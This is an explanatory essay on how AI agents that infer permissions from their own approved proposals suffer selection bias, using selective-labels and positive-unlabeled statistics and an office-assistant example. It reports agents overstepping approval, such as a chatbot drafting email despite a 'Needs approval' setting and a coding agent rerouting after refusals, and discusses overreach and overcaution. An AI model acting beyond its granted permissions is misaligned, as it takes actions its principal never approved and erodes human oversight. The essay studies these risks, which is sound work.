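# Selection bias when an agent infers its permissions from its own approved proposals

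## How an agent's own proposals shape its record of approvals

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools to do things such as send messages, edit files, run commands and pay invoices. Many agents ask for approval before taking some of these actions. An action submitted for approval is a *proposal*, and the person or organisation that the agent works for, and that answers the proposal, is the *principal*. If the system stores each proposal with its answer, the agent can later use this *approval record* to decide which actions it can take without asking.

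Developers already build such systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval thresholds that a system learns from behaviour, so that it stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, present a coding agent that updates a small statistical model after each of the developer's approvals and denials. Five approvals on a utility file make the agent less likely to check in about that file in later sessions, and an approval rate of 90% or more across the stored decisions turns on a general preference for fewer check-ins. They tested the agent on synthetic decisions and have run no formal user study. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found two that turn a user's answers into policy and give the user no way to prevent or reverse the change.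 They note that such systems treat a one-time decision as if it holds in all future circumstances.

An agent's record of approvals covers only the acts it chose to propose. This can cause selection bias, which occurs when the chance that a case enters the data depends on what is being measured. According to *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), for example, people typically watch and rate films they like and rarely rate films they do not, and the recommender system adds further selection. An agent that asks only about acts it expects the principal to approve collects its data in much the same way.

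Let *A* be all the acts open to the agent in its job. The *permitted set*, *P*, contains every act in *A* that the principal would approve if asked and attentive, whether or not the agent ever proposed it. The *inferred boundary* is the agent's estimate of where *P* ends. The *proposal probability*, *e(a)*, is the chance that the agent proposes act *a* when it could. Statisticians call this the propensity; *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) defines it, for films or products, as the probability of observing a rating for a given user and item. An agent with a wrong boundary can fail through *overreach*, which is doing an act outside *P* without asking, or through *needless asking*, which is asking about or avoiding an act inside *P*.

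This section assumes that the principal's wishes are stable and that an approval shows the principal wanted at least the approved act. Both assumptions favor the agent. On the first, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, found that 205 participants chose consistently within a given context, but the 21 engineers whom Shukla and colleagues surveyed reported preferences that shift over time. The second has a counterpart in the permission framework *SkillGuard* (2026), where "Allow this session" suppresses further prompts for the matched capability without widening its original limits. That assumption is doubtful when people are tired. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and about a fifth of those who answered the permission questions said they approve requests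 by default. The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure more than preference. The problems below arise even if every approval is sincere.

### The office assistant

Consider an assistant that handles correspondence and small errands for one manager. After some months its record looks like this.

| Kind of act | Proposals | Approvals | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
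| Reply to a colleague | 280 | 280 | 0 |
| Reply to a client | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small payment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 0 |

These 300 approvals don't settle what the assistant may now do without asking, because at least three kinds of manager would have approved every proposal. One would accept only routine replies and payments of about this size. Another would accept all correspondence and any payment up to some limit. A third would let the assistant do everything in the office, including deletions.

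The approvals in each row also may not extend to every action of that type. If all 280 replies to colleagues were about meeting times, they aren't evidence that the agent may send a reply about a colleague's salary. The two payments show that the manager accepts those amounts to those payees, but they don't establish an upper limit.

The deletions row may be zero because no folder needed clearing, because the model's training makes it reluctant to delete anything, or because the assistant estimated that the manager would refuse. These are all facts about the work or the agent, and the table doesn't record the manager's own view of deletions.

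### Three filters between the permitted set and the record

An act appears in the record as an approval only if the agent proposes it, the proposal prompts a request for approval, and the system keeps the answer.

What an agent proposes depends on the tasks it receives, its tools, its training and its guess about what will be approved. When a client complains, the assistant may draft an apology and never consider a refund. The manager might have welcomed a refund, but the record has no entry for one and doesn't show that the option was missed.

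Whether an agent asks for approval before acting depends mostly on product design. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists a set of read-only commands that run without a prompt by default. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents for scientific computing that can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without a prompt, but always prompt before writing elsewhere in the home directory or submitting a workflow. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action under a permissions policy, whereas its agent mode, working through a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. They also saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking under the setting "Needs approval"; its explanation was that it had inferred permission from their instruction.

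So an act can be frequent and still be missing from the record. The office assistant may have opened thousands of emails, some of them confidential, but if it never asks before reading one, the table has no row for reading. The table therefore doesn't distinguish an act the assistant performs every hour without asking from one it has never considered.

The rule for when an agent asks can also lower its approval rate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which the agent escalates to the user only when its confidence falls below a threshold. Hedwig works similarly. In the demonstration that Shukla and colleagues describe, actions scoring above 0.90 go through silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go through with a flag for later inspection, and only those below 0.20 interrupt the developer. The developer is then asked only about doubtful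 cases, and may refuse a larger share of them even if their preferences haven't changed. Once an action clears the threshold, the agent also stops asking about it, so its evidence about that action is no newer than the last answer it received.

Storage also filters the record. In Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's example prompt for a shell command includes "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a permanent rule for that project. The only refusal it offers is a plain "No". The user can attach a reason, which goes to the model, but a lasting ban requires a separate deny rule. Approvals to modify files last until the session ends. An agent that later read the saved rules would find mostly permissions, even if the user had refused many requests. The user did at least choose each saved rule, and Claude Code offers that option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.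 When an agent infers permission from a pattern of answers, the user has seen no such description. Storage is the easiest of the three filters to repair, since a system can store denials and corrections as well as approvals, as Hedwig does, but this doesn't help with acts that never reached the principal.

### Why the approval rate comes out high

The approval rate that an agent can expect is

Σ *e(a)* · 1[*a* ∈ *P*] / Σ *e(a)*,

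where both sums run over all acts in *A*, and the bracketed term equals 1 for a permitted act and 0 for any other. The proposal probabilities act as weights. If they were equal for all acts, the formula would give the permitted share of *A*. If the agent gives most weight to acts it expects the principal to accept, the formula gives something near 1.

Suppose the agent estimates the probability that the principal will approve each act, and proposes only acts with an estimate of at least 0.95. If the estimates are well calibrated, acts with an estimate of 0.95 are approved 95% of the time, so 300 proposals bring at least 285 approvals on average. This result doesn't depend on the size of *P*. The expected approval rate is at least 95% whether the principal is strict or lax, as long as the agent can find enough safe acts to propose.

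Suppose the office assistant has 1,000 occasions to act over a few months: 600 replies to colleagues, 100 replies to clients, 50 small payments and 250 deletions. Manager A would approve all of them. Manager B would refuse every deletion and the 40 client replies that mention prices, which leaves 710 permitted acts. The assistant proposes 280 replies to colleagues, 18 client replies that don't mention prices and 2 payments. Both managers approve all 300, so the assistant's choice of proposals hides the difference between them. If the assistant had drawn its 300 proposals at random from the 1,000 occasions, A would still have approved all 300, but B would have approved 213 on average.

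For B, the approval rate overstates the permitted share by 29 percentage points. In general, this gap equals the covariance between proposal probability and permission, divided by the average proposal probability. It is zero when the agent's choice of proposals is unrelated to what the principal permits. Reweighting can often correct for unequal proposal probabilities, but only if none of them is zero, and here the probability for deletions is zero.

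A 100% approval rate still shows that the assistant predicts this manager's answers well on the acts it selects, and if it keeps selecting the same way, its next proposal will very probably be approved too. The inference fails when the assistant applies the rate to acts it would not have selected. Rates above 90% occur in practice, as Salerno and colleagues note for Claude Code, and the office assistant would easily pass Hedwig's 90% test. Hedwig limits the damage by keeping separate checks on security-sensitive paths and other structural risks whatever the rate, but those checks come from its designers, not from the approvals.

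### Refusals, unanswered requests and unproposed acts

An act can lack an approval because the principal said no, because the principal never replied, or because the agent never asked.

If wishes are stable, a refusal shows that the refused act lies outside *P*, but it is less clear how far the refusal extends. Salerno and colleagues contrast "you may not read my passwords file" with "do not attempt anything that needs my password", and observe that current prompts give users no good way to say which they mean. One of their interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent's new route respected the earlier refusals.

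An unanswered request is weak evidence of whether the manager would approve the act, since the manager may have been on a plane or closed the window. A system that counts silence as consent adds approvals the manager never gave, and one that counts it as refusal shrinks the inferred boundary for no reason. A less obvious error can occur when the manager replies, but to a different question. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 test scenarios, separates asking for permission from asking for a missing fact, such as "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" If the manager names a file and the system logs this as approval for whatever the agent then does to it, the record contains a permission that nobody gave.

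If an agent never proposes an act, the record contains neither an approval nor a denial of it. This distinction can be lost when software compresses the record. Hedwig's model takes counts of earlier approvals and earlier denials as separate inputs, so a refused act (no approvals, one denial) differs from an unproposed one (none of either). A count of denials alone would not distinguish deletions from replies to colleagues, since both have zero. A single approval rate for the whole record would not show deletions at all.

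### What each error costs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes the asymmetry for a tool classifier that feeds a permission system. Labelling a dangerous tool harmless may let it bypass the rule meant for it, while labelling a harmless tool dangerous usually causes an unnecessary prompt or block. In Shukla and colleagues' rough comparison, a missed check-in can let an unreviewed change to a public interface ship, while an extra one takes two seconds of a developer's time.

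Let *p* be the agent's probability that an act is permitted, *C* the loss if the agent does the act without permission, and *c* the loss from asking one question. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Asking has a loss of *c*, if the principal answers correctly. Acting without asking therefore has the lower expected loss only when *p* exceeds the threshold 1 − *c*/*C*.

If asking a question takes ten seconds and an unwanted reply to a colleague takes five minutes to put right, the assistant should be about 97% sure before it sends one unasked. It should be 99.986% sure before deleting a client folder that would take twenty hours to rebuild, but 83% is enough if the folder goes to the trash and restoring it takes a minute. Pochampally uses the same contrast for an instruction to clean up generated files. Moving a thumbnail to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days is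 reasonable, but permanently deleting it is a different matter, though the user's words are identical. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, some 69% of practitioners said they are less likely to grant a request to delete files than other requests, and 23% said they would never grant one.

Needless questions take more from the principal than the ten seconds needed to answer each one, because they also wear down the attention that later answers depend on. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent, and a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. A principal who no longer reads the prompts offers little protection against overreach. Avoiding an action also has a downside, which may go unnoticed because the work simply does not get done. Mutlu's teaching slides on the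 computer scientist Eric Horvitz's expected-utility analysis use two probability thresholds to separate acting, asking and waiting.

Published measurements of the two errors don't exactly match the definitions used here. Pochampally compared ten models with the majority judgement of three annotators. The models acted in 20% to 59% of the scenarios where the annotators would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of those where the annotators would have acted. The first range covers more than overreach as defined here, because a user might well have approved some of those acts. Yan uses "overreach" for any act beyond the assigned task, including acts that the participant then approved.

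The office assistant has 280 answers as evidence about replies to colleagues, where the threshold is about 97% certainty, but none about permanent deletions, where the threshold is 99.986%.

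## What the record can show about acts that were rarely or never proposed

If a system stores refusals as well as approvals, its approval record is a sample of the principal's answers, and the agent selected the sample. Research on *selective labels* studies such samples. A label is the outcome being predicted, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the cases with observed outcomes aren't a random sample of all cases.

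The office assistant is in the judge's position, and the manager's answer corresponds to the defendant's conduct. The record contains the manager's answer about a deletion only if the assistant proposed it. In one respect the assistant is worse placed than other decision-makers with selective labels. A bank that lends too freely discovers its mistake when borrowers default, but an assistant that sends a reply without asking learns of a mistake only if the manager notices and objects.

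In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes advising a company on automating small loans when he was a graduate student. The company had repayment data only for loans that its human loan officers had granted, so he could check the software's decisions to deny those loans but not its decisions to grant loans that the officers had denied. Similarly, the manager's past answers are enough to check a rule narrower than the assistant's past proposals, such as "reply to clients only about meeting times", but not a rule that extends beyond them to deletions.

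### What a run of approvals rules out

Suppose the manager would refuse a share *q* of all acts of some kind, and the assistant's proposals of that kind are independent random draws from the acts it will face later. The chance of *n* approvals in a row is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

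The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this shortcut to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), as a reminder that a complication nobody has yet seen may still be fairly likely. The bounds for the office assistant are as follows.

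| Kind of act | Approvals, with no refusals | Exact upper bound on refusals | 3/*n* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All acts together | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Reply to a colleague | 280 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Reply to a client | 18 | 15% | 17% |
| Small payment | 2 | 78% | 150% |
| Deletion | 0 | no bound | no bound |

The 1% bound in the top row holds only while the assistant keeps proposing the same mixture of acts, mostly replies to colleagues. Even the 1.1% bound for colleagues holds only if the draws are independent. If the 280 replies belong to 28 email threads of ten replies each, and the manager in effect decides once per thread, the assistant has only 28 independent decisions and the bound is about 10%.

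The formula also gives the number of approvals an irreversible act would need. The threshold for permanently deleting a client folder was 99.986%, so the upper bound on the refusal rate has to fall to 0.014%, which takes about 21,600 approved deletions with no refusals. At ten seconds per answer, these approvals would take the manager 60 hours, three times as long as rebuilding the folder.

The choice between acting and asking requires the probability that the next act is permitted, which is not the same as an upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use 95% bounds to be conservative may get bad results when they use those bounds in later decisions. For example, an assistant that read the 78% bound for payments as an estimate would treat payments as mostly forbidden, even though the manager approved both payments in the record.

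The alternative is a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (a distribution over possible refusal rates) and updates it with the answers. The same paper cautions that priors meant to carry no information can lead to conflicting decisions, as they do for the 18 client replies. A uniform prior, which treats every refusal rate as equally likely, puts the chance that the manager would refuse the next one at 5%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts it at 2.6%. If the 97% threshold for replies to colleagues also applies to clients, the assistant should ask under the first prior and send under the second. For deletions, both priors give 50%, a figure that comes entirely from the prior. The paper recommends a prior that contains whatever information is available. For deletions, this could include the finding by Salerno and colleagues that most practitioners are less willing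 to grant requests to delete files. Such a prior is a guess about this manager based on other people's habits, but the assistant can at least say that it is a guess.

### When the mixture of work changes

Suppose the assistant's job changes, so that 40% of its future acts are replies to colleagues, 30% replies to clients, 20% small payments and 10% deletions. If each row of the table still describes acts of its kind, the bound on the overall refusal rate is the weighted sum of the rows, with 100% for deletions because the manager might refuse all of them:

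0.4 × 1.1% + 0.3 × 15.3% + 0.2 × 77.6% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 31%.

The bound has risen from 1% to 31%, although the manager has given no new answers and has not changed their mind. Payments contribute 15.5 percentage points and deletions another 10. Replies to colleagues, which supplied 280 of the 300 approvals, contribute less than half a point.

The 31% is the sum of three separate 95% bounds. Each can fail with a probability of up to 5%, so the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 15%. For all three to hold together with 95% confidence, each must hold with about 98.3% confidence, which raises the sum to 34%. That is more cautious than a single overall figure needs to be. Another method is to find the highest overall refusal rate at which 300 straight approvals would still have had a 5% chance. That rate is about 26%, and it occurs when the manager refuses 78% of payments, every deletion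 and no replies. With any of these calculations, the assistant's bound for the new job is at least 25 times its bound for the old one.

### Reweighting by the proposal probability

If the record contains too many replies and too few deletions, a natural correction is to weight each answer by the number of acts it represents. Suppose the assistant had proposed each of its 1,000 acts with the probabilities below, and Manager B, who refuses deletions and client replies that mention prices, had answered the proposals. The proposal counts are averages.

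| Kind of act | Occasions | Proposal probability | Proposals | Answer | Acts per answer | Acts represented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply to a colleague | 600 | 0.5 | 300 | approve | 2 | 600 |
| Client reply, no prices | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | approve | 2 | 60 |
| Client reply, with prices | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | refuse | 10 | 40 |
| Small payment | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | approve | 5 | 50 |
| Deletion | 250 | 0.02 | 5 | refuse | 50 | 250 |

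The raw approval rate is 340 out of 349, or 97%. In the last column, 710 of 1,000 acts are permitted, which is the correct figure for Manager B.

The method is *inverse-probability weighting*, and it works for any set of *N* acts. Let *Yᵢ* be 1 if the principal would approve act *i* and 0 otherwise, let *Sᵢ* be 1 if the agent proposes it, and let *eᵢ* be the proposal probability. The estimate of the permitted share is

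(1/*N*) Σ *SᵢYᵢ*/*eᵢ*.

The average value of *Sᵢ* is *eᵢ*, so on average each term equals *eᵢYᵢ*/*eᵢ* = *Yᵢ*, and the sum gives the true permitted share. A variant estimates the answers for unproposed acts alone. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) weights each accepted loan applicant by how much more common similar applicants are among the rejected than among the accepted. For an agent with a single set of proposal probabilities, this weight is proportional to (1 − *e*)/*e*. Each answered deletion would then stand for 49 deletions that the assistant never proposed.

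The cancellation fails if *eᵢ* is zero, because the agent then has no answers to weight. The method therefore needs *overlap*, which means that every kind of act the conclusion covers had some chance of being proposed. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, state a stricter version for medical tests, in which every patient's chance of getting a test lies between some *η* and 1 − *η*. They note that the variance of such estimates grows in proportion to 1/(*η*(1 − *η*)), which is about 11 for *η* = 0.1 and 51 for *η* = 0.02. In the table, each answer about a deletion counts 50 times, so if chance produced three or seven proposed deletions instead of five, as it easily could, the estimated number of forbidden acts would be 190 or 390 instead of 290.

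Chang and Wiens also point out that sharp decision rules leave gaps in the data. A doctor who tests all patients with certain symptoms and no one else learns nothing about the other patients. An agent follows the same kind of rule if it proposes an act exactly when the estimated approval probability is at least 0.95. Its proposal probabilities are then all 1 or 0, so weighting doesn't change the data on the acts it proposed, and neither weighting nor more data under the same rule adds information about the rest.

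One decision-maker's record can sometimes include kinds of cases that are missing from another's. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences among human decision-makers to compare their performance with a model's. Valdrighi and colleagues pool the applicants accepted under all earlier versions of a lending policy, which keeps the smallest acceptance probabilities further from zero. An agent's developers could also pool records from successive models, since a new model may propose acts that the old one avoided. For a single manager, though, the variety is likely to be small, and the tasks and the manager's wishes may have changed along with the model.

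### Context missing from the record

Weighting also requires the right proposal probabilities, and these are wrong if the record omits something that influenced both the proposal and the answer. Suppose there are 100 occasions for a refund, and the manager would approve the 50 for valued clients and refuse the other 50. The assistant has read the correspondence and can usually tell which clients are valued. It proposes a refund with probability 0.4 for a valued client and 0.04 for any other, so on average it gets 20 approvals and 2 refusals. The stored record shows only "refund", with an average proposal probability of 0.22. Weighting by that average gives an estimate of about 91 permitted refunds out of 100, when the true number is 50. Although overlap holds, the weighted estimate is the same as the raw approval rate of 20 out of 22.

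D'Amour calls such unrecorded influences on human decisions "intangibles", and contrasts them with software, whose inputs developers usually know exactly. This gives agents an advantage over judges and loan officers. If the assistant had logged the actual probability of proposing each time, the weights would have been 1/0.4 and 1/0.04 and the estimate would have been 50%, even if the correspondence was gone. The log has to contain the real probability at that moment, not a confidence score that the model writes down afterwards. Even a correct average of 50% doesn't show which refunds the manager wants, so the assistant can't use it as a rule for acting.

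If the record includes neither the context nor the probabilities, it supports only worst-case bounds. Of the 100 refunds, the manager approved 20, refused 2 and never saw 78. The permitted number therefore lies between 20, if the manager would have refused all 78, and 98, if the manager would have approved them all. The office assistant's original record has 300 approvals on 1,000 occasions, so the permitted share lies between 30% and 100%. Both Manager A, at 100%, and Manager B, at 71%, fall within that range. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) find the same division in their work on accuracy and fairness, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They obtain exact answers if recorded attributes account for the selection and overlap holds, but only a range if selection is unrestricted.

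The width of the range depends on how far the proposed rule goes beyond past practice. In D'Amour's loan example, it is proportional to the share of cases that the officers denied and the software would accept. For an agent, the corresponding share consists of acts that the new rule would allow but the agent has never proposed. The range is narrow if the rule extends past practice slightly, and widest if the rule is "do everything in the office".

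Additional assumptions can reduce the uncertainty about acts that were rarely or never proposed. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, assume a maximum rate at which the probability of a good outcome can change with distance from the observed cases. For payments, the chance of approval might fall by at most one percentage point for every extra $10. If the manager would certainly approve $50, then $150 has at least a 90% chance, but for $1,050 the lower bound is zero. However, Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that accepted cases alone can't reveal the maximum rate when a sharp threshold decides who is accepted, and in one test they estimate it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. The assumption may also fit permissions badly, because a manager with a firm limit of $100 would approve $100 and refuse $100.01.

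Another way to fill gaps in the record is to trust the judgment of whoever selected the cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding data to the record when human consistency is a sign of correctness. If every experienced doctor declines to test a certain kind of patient, there may be a good reason. An agent's consistent failure to propose an act is much weaker evidence that its manager would refuse it. The assistant may avoid deletions because of its training, and a thousand copies of the same model would avoid them too, without any having consulted the manager.

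### Refitting on selected answers

If the agent also uses the estimate from its record to choose its next proposals, and updates it with the answers, an early error can persist because the agent may not make the proposals whose answers would correct it.

Counting unproposed acts as refusals can create such an error. Chang and Wiens describe the medical version, in which researchers record untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on these records may learn to recommend fewer tests for women, who would then remain undertested. An assistant that counted unproposed deletions as refused would conclude that the manager forbids them, and would never propose one that could show otherwise.

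Leaving the unproposed acts out can be just as damaging. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with a small example in their paper on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the population they describe, though the example doesn't depend on that effect. Translated into proposals, 10% of acts are familiar and 90% are unfamiliar, and the principal would approve all of them. The agent's model has a single number *θ*, which can't be negative. It scores familiar acts *θ* and unfamiliar acts −*θ*, converts each score into an approval probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and proposes acts that score at least zero.

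If the agent saw the answers for all acts, the best available value would be *θ* = 0. Familiar and unfamiliar acts would each get a 50% chance of approval, which is too low, but the agent would propose everything. If it instead starts with *θ* slightly above zero, it proposes only familiar acts, and the principal approves them all. A higher *θ* fits these answers better, so refitting raises *θ* to the highest value allowed. If that value is 5, the model gives familiar acts a 99.3% chance of approval and unfamiliar acts 0.7%. Every later round produces the same approvals and the same fit. The model fits the agent's record almost perfectly but is wrong about 90% of the acts open to the agent.

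Here the agent errs by needlessly asking about or avoiding acts that the principal would welcome. But the direction of the error depends on how the model is structured. A model with a separate estimate for each kind of act would have left unfamiliar acts at their starting value. A model with a single approval rate for all acts would have put them at 100%, which would lead to overreach if the principal would refuse them. The same run of approvals can lead to either error, so a developer can't tell from the record alone which one to expect.

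The paper also reports a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. It compares several ways of retraining with an ideal learner that sees every applicant's outcome. A method that reused data from the previous deployments did almost exactly as badly as retraining on accepted applicants only. A method that combines probability weights with a predictive model diverged. The paper suggests this may be because the method's assumptions fail under sharp thresholds. The paper's own method, which assumes a near-worst case for the applicants without outcomes, came closest to the ideal learner. In the main comparison, however, this method was given the correct limit on how fast outcomes change, which a real lender or agent would not have.

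### Giving every act a chance of being proposed

The remedy is to build overlap into the design. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* for systems in which a lightweight predictor decides which actions a more compute-intensive model will carry out. If the predictor gives an action a low score, the system never runs it and so never corrects the score. They suggest checking a random sample of the suppressed actions at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on the predictor's scores. Every action then has a known minimum chance of selection, and the inverse weights are available because the system itself assigned the probabilities. Ordinary randomness in the agent's choices is not enough, because it only affects the choice among actions above the threshold and leaves those below it with a probability of zero.

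To learn about applicants it would normally reject, a bank has to lend them money, whereas an agent that asks first, like the office assistant, only has to ask a question, provided it waits for the answer. With a minimum proposal probability of 2%, the assistant would ask about five of its 250 deletions on average, and answering would take the manager less than a minute. The chance that it would ask about none is 0.6%. One answer is enough to tell Manager A from Manager B, which the 300 selected approvals could not do.

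The same five questions are much less useful for showing that deletions are safe. If the manager approves all five, the upper bound on the refusal rate is still 45%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 approvals in a row, or about ten minutes of the manager's time. That might justify moving files to a recoverable trash folder without asking, where the assistant needs to be only 83% sure. It is far from enough for permanent deletion, so the assistant should keep asking before each one.

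Odd proposals at random moments could also tire the manager faster, and weighting magnifies the resulting mistakes. If the manager approves one deletion without reading the prompt, and the proposal probability was 2%, that approval counts as 50 permitted deletions. The manager's answer should also not depend on why the assistant asked, but a manager who knows that a proposal is only a test may approve it without much thought. D'Amour notes a similar assumption in evaluations of human decisions, where the outcome must depend on the decision and not on who or what made it.

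Whether every act has a minimum chance of being proposed also depends on how finely the developer lists the acts. A developer can set a minimum for each of four kinds of act, but "small payment" includes payments to new payees, payments in advance and payments that split a larger bill, and the agent may still never propose some of these. A finer list requires more questions, and any list will omit acts that nobody thought of. Wang and colleagues leave open how large the minimum should be when the predictor and the available actions keep changing, and how much the noisy weights would reduce the saving from selective execution.

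A developer should still log the proposal probabilities, since this takes almost no effort and can't be done afterwards. The case for random proposals is strongest for common acts with recoverable consequences, where a few dozen answers can change what the agent does. A uniform minimum proposal probability is also a crude way to use the principal's attention, because it ignores how much the agent would learn from each answer.

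## Learning when only approvals are kept

Some systems store approvals and drop refusals. Claude Code, for example, saves "don't ask again" rules, but a plain "No" leaves no lasting entry. In such a list, an act the principal refused looks the same as one the agent never proposed, and the approval rate is 100% however often the principal refused.

Machine learning researchers call learning from this kind of data *positive-unlabeled learning*. The learner has some examples that certainly belong to a class, the labeled positives, and a pool of unlabeled examples that may or may not belong. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked with a database of proteins that take part in signaling across cell membranes. Its curators list only proteins that belong, so all other proteins are unlabeled, and some of those belong in the database too. For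 an agent, the approved acts are the labeled positives, and all other possible acts are unlabeled, some permitted and some forbidden. Positive-unlabeled learning uses that mixture to estimate how much more the principal permits, unlike methods that draw a boundary around the approved acts alone.

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, describe a close medical parallel. Doctors test both ill and healthy patients but may store only the positive results. A healthy patient who tested negative then has the same file as an untested patient.

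### Dividing by a constant

Let *m*(*x*) be the chance that the principal permits an act with features *x*, and let *r*(*x*) be the chance that the record contains an approval for it. A developer can train an ordinary classifier to estimate *r*(*x*) from the record, but *r*(*x*) is lower than *m*(*x*) if some permitted acts have no recorded approval.

Elkan and Noto correct for the difference by assuming that the labeled positives are *selected completely at random*. Every permitted act then has the same chance *c* of a stored approval, whatever its features. Since forbidden acts never get one,

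*r*(*x*) = *c* · *m*(*x*) + 0 · (1 − *m*(*x*)) = *c* · *m*(*x*),

and therefore

*m*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) / *c*.

If the classifier gives a client reply a 30% chance of having a stored approval, and half of all permitted acts have one (*c* = 0.5), the chance that the principal permits the reply is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Dividing by *c* doesn't change the order of the acts, so the uncorrected classifier ranks them correctly. An agent still needs *c* to calculate the probability it compares with the threshold for acting without asking.

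To estimate *c*, Elkan and Noto set aside some labeled examples and average the classifier's output over them. The output for each example should equal *c* if the principal is certain to permit acts with its features. They tested this on artificial data with 500 positives, 20% of them labeled, and 1,000 negatives. Twenty held-out examples gave an estimate of 0.193, close to the true value of 0.2.

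### One record, several permitted sets

Suppose an agent is capable of 1,000 acts, and its record contains 300 approvals. The number of permitted acts is 300 divided by *c*, the share of permitted acts that the agent proposed.

| Share of permitted acts proposed | Permitted acts | Permitted among the 700 without an approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 300 | 0 (0%) |
| 50% | 600 | 300 (43%) |
| 30% | 1,000 | 700 (100%) |

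The record is the same in all three rows. A longer record wouldn't help, because 3,000 approvals on 10,000 acts would still fit all three possibilities.

The discarded refusals could have distinguished the rows. If the agent proposed forbidden acts as often as permitted ones, the second row would involve 500 proposals and 200 refusals, and the third 300 proposals and no refusals. Even a count of proposals, without details of the refused acts, would have been enough. Such a count would help much less with an agent that asks only about safe acts.

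In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2020) explain that the share of positives isn't identifiable without further assumptions, because a small number of labels could mean that positives are rare or that few of them are labelled. One common assumption is that some recognisable group of examples is entirely positive. Suppose the office assistant's manager would approve any reply to a colleague, and the record has 280 approvals for 600 such replies. Then *c* is about 47%, and the 300 approvals would imply about 643 permitted acts, provided that the assistant proposed permitted acts of every other kind at the same rate.

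According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018), the usual assumptions all attribute missing labels as much as possible to infrequent labeling rather than to a scarcity of positives. Applied to permissions, this means choosing the largest permitted set that fits the record. For example, if no feature in the record distinguishes the 1,000 acts, the classifier outputs 0.3 for every act. The estimate of *c* is then also 0.3, and the correction classifies all 1,000 acts as permitted. A wrong candidate in a protein database may waste some of a biologist's time, but an agent that makes the same mistake exceeds its permissions.

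A developer can also go wrong by treating the unlabeled acts as a fair sample of all acts. If the principal permits 600 of the 1,000 acts, the permitted share is 60% overall but only 43% among the 700 left after the 300 approved acts are removed. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that ignoring this difference biases the estimated error of a classifier.

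### When the agent proposes the safest acts first

The completely-at-random assumption requires a permitted deletion to be as likely to appear in the record as a permitted reply about a meeting. An agent that starts with the acts it considers safest violates this assumption. Bekker and Davis's survey describes a similar pattern, *probabilistic gap* labeling, in which positives that more closely resemble negatives are less likely to be labeled. For instance, diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose. An agent with a sharp cutoff for its proposals is a more extreme case, because permitted acts below the cutoff are never labeled.

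Over the office assistant's 1,000 occasions, Manager A would approve everything, and Manager B would refuse deletions and client replies that mention prices. The chance that an approval is stored averages 45.4% over the 300 approved acts, so the correction divides each row's approvals by 0.454.

| Kind of act | Occasions | Approvals | Estimated permitted | Manager A permits | Manager B permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
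| Reply to a colleague | 600 | 280 | 617 | 600 | 600 |
| Client reply, no prices | 60 | 18 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Client reply, with prices | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Small payment | 50 | 2 | 4 | 50 | 50 |
| Deletion | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 661 | 1,000 | 710 |

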